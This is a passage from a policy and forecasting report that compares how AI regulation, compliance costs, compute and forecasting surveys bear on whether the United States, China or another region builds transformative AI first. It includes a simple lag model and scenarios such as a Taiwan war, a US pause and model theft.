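| Stargate UAE, first phase | 250,000 | 3 years | 12 days |
| Average planned EU center | About 115,000 | 7 years | 25 days |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| Sarvam's chips, India | 4,096 | 190 years | 2 years |

With present methods, only Colossus 2 could finish in less than a year. If both started on the same day using the method that needs less computation, Horinger would finish about a month after Colossus 2. Companies sometimes hold back a finished model for more than a month, so whoever found the method first would probably win, and the number of chips would matter much less.

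Such a discovery could come from a small lab. Liang told investors that research on step-by-step reasoning needed mostly ideas and very few chips. But larger labs can test more ideas, and the benefits of some methods only appear in big experiments, so American companies would still be the most likely to find it.

A lab elsewhere would also have to keep the method secret long enough to use it. That would be a big change for Chinese developers in particular, who publish their models partly to "enlist the global AI community", as the technology specialist Alvin Graylin put it in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Liang has promised to publish even DeepSeek's strongest model. If DeepSeek found the cheaper method and kept that promise, American labs could soon be using it on more than ten times as many chips.

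## Whether regulation changes where frontier AI is built

There is only weak evidence that the European Union lacks a frontier AI developer because of its AI law, the best known in the world, although critics of the law often blame it. The law's requirements for frontier models apply to any company that sells a model in the EU, so a developer can't avoid them by training elsewhere. The direct cost of complying is probably well under 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Regulation has had clearer effects on where companies put data centers and on when Europeans get new products.

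### Sale, site and nationality

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models bind every provider that places one on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere. A model that OpenAI trains in Texas and sells in Paris therefore carries the same duties as one that Mistral trains and sells in France. Mistral could not avoid these duties by moving its training runs to Texas unless it also stopped selling in the EU.

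The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model meant for the EU will exceed a set amount of training compute, but a European lab that wanted to train a transformative system and study it internally would face few obstacles under the Act.

A law that applies wherever a product is sold can still be harder on local companies. An American developer can launch at home and comply with European rules later, but a European startup's first customers are usually European, so it has to comply from the beginning.

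Planning and energy rules apply to particular sites, so a company can avoid them by building elsewhere, and many do. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s, and the Dutch government restricted the largest ones to a few locations. Building elsewhere reduces a region's compute, but it doesn't necessarily change who develops the model, since a European company can rent chips in Ohio and still answer to a European government.

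Which country's copyright law applies depends mostly on where the copying happens, so copyright can influence where developers train models. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there. Japan has allowed most training on copyrighted works since 2019, which gives developers a small reason to train there. The EU's AI Act limits the benefit of moving, because anyone selling a model in the EU needs a policy for respecting European copyright wherever they trained it. Liability usually depends on where the harm occurs, so moving training elsewhere doesn't avoid it.

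The US government has also begun to treat developers differently because of their nationality. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had made sure that US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies." To avoid that kind of request, a developer would have to move its headquarters rather than just lease chips abroad, and Washington would have many ways to stop the move.

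### The rules in December 2026

#### The European Union

Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces to Article 51. Developers of those models must also test them for serious risks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

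The threshold is low by current standards. With its chips at 40% of their peak speed, Colossus 2 would pass it in

10²⁵ ÷ (1,100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 23,000 seconds, or a little over six hours

Huawei's site at Horinger would take about three and a half days. Kimi K3's final training run used an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also over the threshold, so Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI if it sells K3 in Europe.

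A Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, while its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Developers can prove compliance in other ways, and Meta, which refused to sign the Code in 2025, is still bound by the Act.

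The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Europe has therefore been able to enforce its frontier rules for only four months.

In June 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. These rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The EU delayed them partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

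#### The United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of a model. Few other laws cover unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, and takes effect in January 2027.

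Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. More recent proposals combine an override with federal requirements for developers. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from regulating model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

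A Senate proposal would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and they hadn't published a text by mid-September.

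#### China and other countries

China's registration rules for generative AI restrict training very little, because they exempt research on models that the Chinese public can't use. Before offering a service to the public, companies must pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as safety, and register the service. China's internet regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, so registration evidently isn't a great barrier for established companies. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, the first version to mention AI, took effect on January 1, 2026, as McGuire, Duffy and colleagues note in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

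| Jurisdiction | Main rules relevant to frontier models | What brings a developer under them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation and copyright duties; safety duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Selling a model in the EU |
| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports for large developers | Developing or offering large models there |
| United States, federal | Voluntary review before release; export controls on specific models | Being an American developer |
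| China | Security assessment, registration and labels | Offering a service to the public in mainland China |
| South Korea | Risk management above 10²⁶ FLOP, since January 2026 | Affecting the Korean market or Korean users |
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Agreeing to take part |
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no fines | Developing or using AI in Japan |
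| India | Voluntary guidelines; labels on synthetic media | Serving Indian users, for the labels |
| Gulf states | Mostly strategies and ethical guidelines | Agreeing to follow them |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before training a model. A few apply during training or internal use, but they only require developers to provide information or take precautions. The rules could still influence a company's choice of country if complying with them is expensive enough.

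### What compliance costs beside a training run

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries to test the model. It assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen this work by a third. It then added outside testing, including a second round in case the model failed the first, and a fixed €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is

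€644,000 (internal testing) + €410,000 (outside testing) + €360,000 (paperwork) ≈ €1.4 million

The Future Society estimated that such a model would need a total investment of almost €2 billion, so compliance would add 0.07%. The share was higher, at 1.34%, for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because compliance costs rise much more slowly than training costs.

These percentages depend on what counts as the cost of the model. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse, and put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. Compliance for GPT-4 comes to about €1 million by the same method, which is 0.2% of the larger figure but nearly 3% of the smaller one.

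Training has become far more expensive since GPT-4. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted only the part of the chips' value that a run uses up, and projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. At $1.17 to the euro, €1.4 million is about $1.65 million:

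$1.65 million ÷ $1 billion ≈ 0.17%

Even if the true cost of compliance were ten times higher, it would still be under 2%. In mid-2026 Anthropic was spending $1.65 million on compute about every 22 minutes.

The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, so it had a reason to make them look cheap. It also worked from the European Parliament's draft, before the law was final. But that draft was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation, and a separate estimate is similar. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that a large company with mature safety work would need no more than one extra program manager, one lawyer and one engineer to follow the safety provisions. At $500,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year.

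Brundage made one exception, for a target in the second draft of the Code. It would have had companies spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as on their largest non-safety project. To meet it, a company would have had to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically shrink its other work. The final Code has no such target, but that single line in a technical document could have made compliance hundreds of times more expensive.

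Critics often quote much higher costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 per system or model, and up to 17% of development costs. Germany's statistical office estimated costs of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. Such costs could ruin a small company that makes hiring software, but they matter little to a developer training a billion-dollar model. €400,000 is less than 0.05% of the cost of that model.

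*Red Teaming AI Policy* also argues that expensive rules give companies a reason to restructure their work so that fewer duties apply, while heavy fines push them to obey the letter of the law. The fines should be the stronger motive for frontier developers. The Act lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That is about 900 times the estimated cost of compliance.

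Delay could cost a developer more than compliance staff. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and a new model would raise that by 10%. It would then lose about $80 million for each month of delay, or 50 times the direct cost of compliance. These figures are invented, but they suggest that estimates based on salaries miss the largest cost. This cost depends on selling in Europe, so moving the training run elsewhere would not reduce it.

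### Does regulation explain Europe's position?

In a Council on Foreign Relations collection by McGuire and colleagues, Duffy compares jurisdictions with permissive AI rules to offshore financial centers, which attract capital by regulating it lightly. If that comparison held for frontier models, strict jurisdictions would lose developers to permissive ones.

There is little sign so far that regulation changes where frontier AI is built. California has one of the strictest state AI laws, SB 53, and is still home to OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI work. China is second in the world in frontier AI, even though it checks the political content of chatbots before release, which no European government does. Japan has permissive copyright rules and an AI law without fines, yet its developers trail well behind. Britain isn't bound by the EU's AI Act but has no large independent frontier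 developer. Permissive rules are clearly not enough to produce a frontier developer, and strict ones don't always drive developers away. But these places differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of regulation, and SB 53 is less than a year old.

The timing also counts against the AI Act as an explanation. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, seven years after Google bought DeepMind, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had started from scratch in the previous fifty years. Well before the Commission drafted the Act, Europe lacked companies with the money and data centers to build frontier models.

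This rules out the Act as the original cause of Europe's shortfall, but not older regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The shortfall's early date also doesn't show whether the AI Act is now making it harder to close. Investors knew about the coming rules for years and may have put their money elsewhere. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined the leaders of dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. They had an interest in lighter rules, but they also know their own costs better than outsiders.

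#### Late launches

European customers have often had to wait for American AI products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 because of the same regulator and launched it in March 2025. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed EU competition law.

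These cases are good evidence that regulation affects who can use AI and when. But the delays came from privacy and competition law, and they ended before the AI Act's duties for models began. The delayed products were also American, and their late launch might even help a European competitor by leaving it more of its home market for a few months.

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) makes the broader claim that strict rules slow AI adoption in Europe. It reports adoption in software development of 73% in the United States, 68% in Asia and 52% in the EU, but doesn't give a source for these percentages or test other causes. Slow adoption also wouldn't explain why Europe builds fewer frontier models, since at most it would reduce a European developer's revenue at home.

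#### Capital, energy and a divided market

A shortage of capital explains more of Europe's lag in frontier AI than regulation does. In 2025, private investment in AI was about 14 times larger in the United States than in Europe. A single billion-dollar training run would have used about 5% of that year's private investment in European AI companies, while complying with the AI Act would have used less than 0.01%.

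Energy prices explain much less. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, but power is a small part of a data center's cost, and delays in connecting to the grid matter more. The best case for blaming regulation therefore rests on planning and grid rules for data center sites and has little to do with the AI Act.

Europe's market is also divided. Companies that expand across the EU deal with 27 systems of company, employment and insolvency law, and two dozen languages. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between member states hold back trade in services as much as a 110% tariff would. American companies face the same barriers when they sell in Europe, but they can grow large at home first.

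These explanations overlap with regulation, because differing national laws are a form of regulation and a divided market makes startups less attractive to investors. Regulation therefore contributes to Europe's position. The rules most likely to matter are the older ones that keep companies small, and repealing the AI Act would leave those in place.

The EU's current deregulation is a modest test of whether regulation changes where frontier AI is built. The wider package of digital reforms should save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in just over two days. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry groups call the reforms too slow and digital-rights groups think they go too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen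 Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real". If European developers are still far behind in 2028, supporters of deregulation could reasonably argue that Europe never really deregulated.

### Do American reviews slow American developers?

The United States has recently delayed its own frontier models more visibly than the EU has. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The reviews are voluntary, and officials have no power under the order to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration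 finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it a month later.

In practice the government had stronger tools. Within two weeks of the order, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models on June 30 (Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*), after most users had been without them for a little under three weeks.

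Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do." He had reviewed research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft, objected that officials were choosing who got access "company by company", without any law or process.

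Stamos is probably right that such delays help Chinese companies compete for customers. If every American release came 30 days late and Chinese releases didn't, China's lag on released models would shrink from 4–8 months to 3–7 months. But the review comes after training, so it wouldn't change which country trained the better model first. A developer can presumably keep using a finished model for its own research while officials examine it. A delay might even slow Chinese labs slightly by postponing their distillation of American models.

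Reviews could affect who builds first by reducing developers' income, but the loss is probably small. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to a company's revenue, a 30-day delay would cost it about $400 million, roughly 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year. Investors don't seem to have worried much, since Anthropic's record share offering came less than five months after the government lifted its restrictions.

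Limits on foreign nationals could do more harm. A ban that covered a company's own staff would stop its foreign researchers from working with its best model. The Senate proposal would also matter more than a 30-day review if officials used it to block a profitable model for a year or more. A requirement to pass safety tests before training a larger model, or before using one to automate research, would slow development directly. If the United States adopted such a rule and China didn't, a delay of four to eight months could erase the American lead.

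## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Only a few published forecasts address a question close to which region will build transformative AI first. They all favor the United States, alone or together with its allies, but the probability they give it ranges from 39% to at least 74%, mostly because the questions differ. A simple calculation from the measured capability lags between the United States and China puts China's chance between 1% and 40%, depending on how soon transformative AI arrives and how much the gap can change before then.

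### Expert surveys

In 2022 Kilian and colleagues asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums how likely each of three regions was to be the first to build high-level AI, meaning AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. The 79 respondents' ratings averaged 0.78 for the United States and Western Europe, 0.54 for Asia-Pacific, and 0.27 for Africa and Latin America.

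These ratings aren't probabilities. Only one region can be first, so the three probabilities must add up to 1, but the ratings add up to 1.59 because respondents rated every option separately. Dividing each rating by 1.59 gives about 49%, 34% and 17%. Another reasonable method is to treat the ratings as independent probabilities and keep only the cases in which exactly one region succeeds. Each region's share is then proportional to its odds, which are the rating divided by one minus the rating:

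0.78 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 3.55

0.54 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1.17

0.27 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.37

The odds add up to 5.09, and dividing each by that total gives shares of 70%, 23% and 7%. The same answers can therefore make the United States and Europe either an even bet or a strong favorite.

Even 7% looks high for Africa and Latin America, which have no frontier developer and almost no large AI sites. Respondents probably avoided the bottom of the scale, since none of the survey's 47 options averaged below 0.27. Kilian and colleagues counted Japan and Australia with the United States and Europe. They put India, Russia and the Middle East in Asia-Pacific with China, so the 34% is not an estimate for China alone.

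In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated where such systems would be produced ten years after the first one, assuming the first was a machine learning system built by 2040. The median answers were 40% for the United States, 30% for China, 10% for Europe and 10% for everywhere else. Of the 57 people who answered, 34 put the United States above China, 15 put China above the United States, and 8 rated them equally.

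That question is related to who will be first, but it asks about shares of production a decade later, so someone certain that the United States would be first could still have answered 40%. Caviola and Saad also counted a system as produced wherever it first qualifies as a digital mind, so a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi might not count as American. And a system could transform the economy without having any experiences. The survey is better evidence that experts expect China to be a major producer within ten years of the first system, whoever builds that system.

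### Prediction markets and analysts

On Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, people bet play money on which country will be the first where AI causes real GDP to grow at an annualized rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter. In December 2025 the market's 25 traders gave the United States 39%, China 22%, Singapore 6%, Britain and India 5% each, and the European Union and Switzerland 3% each.

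That works out to about 6.8% growth in three months. A small country could reach that with a few very large projects, which may be why Singapore came third. The winner also needn't have built the AI itself. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the countries that lead in frontier models won't necessarily gain the most economically. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of doubts about American developers.

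Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is much closer to this report's question. By November 2025, 61 users of the forecasting site had given Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. All three are American if developers are classified by their parent company's country, so the American share was at least 74%. The remaining 26% covered every other developer, including Meta and all the Chinese labs. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was also the favorite in two Manifold markets. Counting DeepMind as British would move Alphabet's 34.6% to Western Europe and leave OpenAI and Anthropic with 39%.

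In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a for-profit company, and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. They apparently don't expect the Chinese or US government to take over development before then.

Some market titles are misleading. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* stood at 60%, but it resolves "yes" if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, whichever is first. The market had three traders, so it would be poor evidence even if its resolution terms matched its title.

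Such forecasts have little track record to judge them by. One settled question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved yes in May 2024, and forecasters had put the probability at 83%. One success is weak evidence of accuracy, but the 83% suggests that these forecasters weren't dismissing China.

Analysts have mostly made their predictions in words rather than probabilities. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future judged China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, but thought Chinese models might do better at times and in certain sectors. China could still have a substantial chance of being first, because that requires only a short lead at the right moment. But Chinese developers don't sound confident. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then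 technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American labs had ten to 100 times as much compute.

| Forecast | United States | China | Western Europe | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, scaled | 49–70%, with Western Europe, Japan and Australia | 23–34%, with the rest of Asia | Included with the United States | First high-level AI |
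| Caviola and Saad | 40% | 30% | 10% | Share of production after ten years |
| Manifold | 39% | 22% | 11% | First explosive economic growth |
| Metaculus | At least 74% | At most 26% | At most 26% | First AGI, by developer |

### A simple lag model

None of these forecasts shows how its numbers follow from the evidence. The model below does, but it is only an illustration.

Suppose a rival would reach the threshold for transformative AI on average L months after the United States. The actual difference between the two dates varies around L, with a standard deviation of s months. If the difference follows a bell curve, then

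probability that the rival is first = Φ(−L ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a rival seven months behind with s at 12 months, L ÷ s is 0.58, and 28% of the curve lies below −0.58.

| Rival's average lag | s = 6 months | s = 12 months | s = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 7 months | 12% | 28% | 39% |
| 11 months | 3% | 18% | 32% |
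| 24 months | Under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |

The probability depends heavily on L. Seven months is Epoch AI's average lag for China, but that is a backward-looking figure, and L should be forward-looking. Forward-looking estimates ran from 8.6 to 11 months, so 28% may be too high.

It is easy to confuse s with uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone might be unsure of the American date by five years and of the Chinese date by five years, yet fairly sure that the two will be close together, since most of what could delay one country would also delay the other. If both dates have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, then

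s = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If σ is 60 months, s is 12 months when ρ is 0.98 and 6 months when ρ is 0.995. Published research, distillation and researchers who move between countries keep ρ high.

The 24-month row is a guess for Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf, since nobody has measured their lags well. A region would also have to beat China, which makes 2% slightly too high. But a bell curve probably understates the chance of extreme surprises, which is a reason to raise the figure.

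### Why the arrival date matters

If transformative AI arrived next month, the present leader would almost certainly build it. Over 15 years, companies can fail, governments can change course and chip industries can catch up. A simple way to represent this is to let the gap drift at random. If it typically changes by v months in one year, and each year's change is independent of the last, then after t years

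s = v × √t

The past offers a rough check on v. Under this kind of drift, the chance that a rival takes the lead at some point within t years is twice the chance that it is ahead at the end. With a seven-month lag, China's chance of leading at some point in the four years since the start of 2023 would have been 56% with v at 6 months and 24% with v at 3 months. China never took the lead on broad measures, so 3 months may be more accurate, but one four-year period can't rule out 6.

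Forecasters disagree widely about t. In November 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

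AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a later median of 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

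The table applies the drift model to these dates, counting from December 2026 and assuming that China is seven months behind.

| Forecast | Years away | China first, v = 3 months | China first, v = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI by the end of 2027 | 1 | 1% | 12% |
| Hassabis, AGI within two to three years | 2–3 | 5–9% | 20–25% |
| Metaculus, first general AI in November 2030 | 4 | 12% | 28% |
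| Erdil, full automation in 2040 | 14 | 27% | 38% |
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 21 | 31% | 40% |

These milestones differ, and some fall short of transformative AI. Legg expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If full AGI is the better stand-in for transformative AI, his forecast implies a wait of four to seven years. China's chance is then 12–19% with the smaller drift and 28–33% with the larger one.

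A single date also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the year they considered most likely. Their median dates were later because they thought a long delay was more plausible than a much earlier arrival. The range on Metaculus also extends further towards later dates, running from March 2028 to October 2036 with a median of November 2030.

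It is therefore better to average over several dates. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, put it above 50%. Suppose that such an explosion means arrival in two years, and that transformative AI otherwise arrives in 2040. With v at 6 months, China's chances in the two cases are 20% and 38%:

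Kokotajlo, at 50%: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 38% = 29%

Erdil, at 20%: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 34%

With v at 3 months, the results are about 16% and 22%. The large disagreement about dates changes China's chance by only 5 or 6 percentage points, while halving the drift changes it by 12 or 13. Better evidence on how leads change would therefore be more useful here than another survey about arrival dates.

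The results of those surveys also aren't very stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

The model also holds the average lag at seven months, but the American lead in chips could widen it. If the lag grew by two months a year, it would reach 15 months after four years, and China's chance with v at 6 months would fall from 28% to 11%. If the lag shrank by a month a year, China's chance would rise to 40%. A growing lag seems more likely this decade, and a shrinking one more likely after 2030, when Chinese chip production could improve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to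 superintelligence, which is another reason to expect that the lag won't shrink quickly.

A Chinese lead on a broad leaderboard would be strong evidence against that expectation. Under the sensible test that State of AI proposes, a Chinese lab has to reach first place on a widely followed ranking of overall ability and stay visible there after routine updates. Kimi K3's first place for building web pages was too narrow to pass.

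### Events that could overturn the ranking

Random drift is a poor description of a war or a theft, which could change the lag by many months at once.

#### A war over Taiwan

A war would stop most production of American AI chips, so its effect depends on when it happens. If developers were within a year or so of transformative AI, they would have to finish with the chips already installed. Most of those are American, so China's chance would fall.

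An earlier war would probably raise China's chance. If the war delayed transformative AI from four years away to eight, the longer wait alone would raise that chance from 12% to 20% with v at 3 months, or from 28% to 34% with v at 6 months. China could also gain ground in that time if its chip factories kept working. Europe, Japan and the Gulf would lose most of whatever chance they had.

The timing of a war over Taiwan may depend on AI progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists triggering a war among the dangers of an AI race. Beijing would have the strongest motive to attack if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, and in that case a war would be most likely when American developers were already close to transformative AI. Early signs of a war would include Chinese inspections of ships bound for Taiwan, insurers withdrawing cover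 from those ships, and technology companies evacuating engineers. Large-scale packaging of advanced chips outside Taiwan would be a sign that a war would do less damage to American AI.

#### An American slowdown

If American developers stopped work for several months and Chinese developers didn't, the pause would come straight off the lag. Starting from seven months behind with s at 12 months, China's chance would change as follows:

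| American pause | Remaining lag | China first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 28% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 37% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 47% |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 66% |

These figures are probably too high for China. Chinese labs learn from American models and research, so they would also slow down once there was less to copy. If they lost half a month of progress for each month of the pause, a six-month pause would raise China's chance to 37%, not 47%. A pause that China matched would delay transformative AI without changing China's lag.

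A long one-sided pause seems unlikely. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier for claiming more about the dangers of a Chinese lead than it demonstrates, but both writers agree that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. A sign of a pause would be a rule or agreement that limits training or automated research, after which the largest training runs stop growing. Later release dates alone would not be enough evidence.

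#### Theft of a model

Theft would raise China's chance of being first if Chinese agents took a model that comes shortly before the transformative one. China's lag would then fall to almost nothing. Its chance would rise toward 50% but probably stay below it, because China would have far fewer chips to run the stolen model and train the next one. Stealing the finished transformative system wouldn't make China first, because an American company would already have trained it.

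*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) relays a proposal from Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion.

The lag model can show what this would cost. With s at 12 months, a three-month pause raises China's chance from 28% to 37%, and a theft raises it to about 50%. If the pause prevented theft completely, it would improve America's odds of being first only if the chance of theft without it was above

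(37 − 28) ÷ (50 − 28) ≈ 40%

That is a high threshold, but Christiano's main reason for the pause is different. After a theft, American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models behaving dangerously. Someone worried about that would accept a pause even if the risk of theft were much lower.

Outsiders might learn of a theft from an indictment or from a developer's sudden change in security. A Chinese model that improved far more than expected given its developer's chips would be a weaker sign, because distillation or a good new idea could produce a similar improvement.

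#### A new method that needs little compute

If training models became much cheaper, the American lead in chips would matter less, so s in the lag model would be larger for every rival. With s at 24 months, China's chance rises to 39%, and a region 24 months behind has a 16% chance of beating the United States. That region would still have to beat all the others to be first.

In 2022, many experts thought current methods would need to change. Respondents to a survey by Kilian and colleagues gave a rating of 0.50 to reaching high-level AI with current machine learning alone, 0.60 to an entirely new approach and 0.72 to a mixture of the two. They also rated a new insight (0.71) as a likelier cause of sudden progress than better use of existing computing power (0.56). They answered before most of the recent progress with large models, so they might rate current methods higher today.

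CSET identified brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, alongside machine learning, as areas of Chinese research that might lead to advanced AI. It built a prototype "watchboard" so analysts could follow the people and institutions involved. The clearest public sign of a more efficient method would be a small developer matching frontier models on private tests with a tiny fraction of the usual compute. A lab that found such a method might want to hide it, so it would also be worth noticing if a company like DeepSeek suddenly stopped publishing. If American labs found the method first, it would favor the United States.

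#### Adding the events to the estimate

Each event contributes its own probability multiplied by China's chance if it happens. Suppose China's chance is 20% in the ordinary course of events, and there is a one-in-five chance of some event that makes the race even:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%

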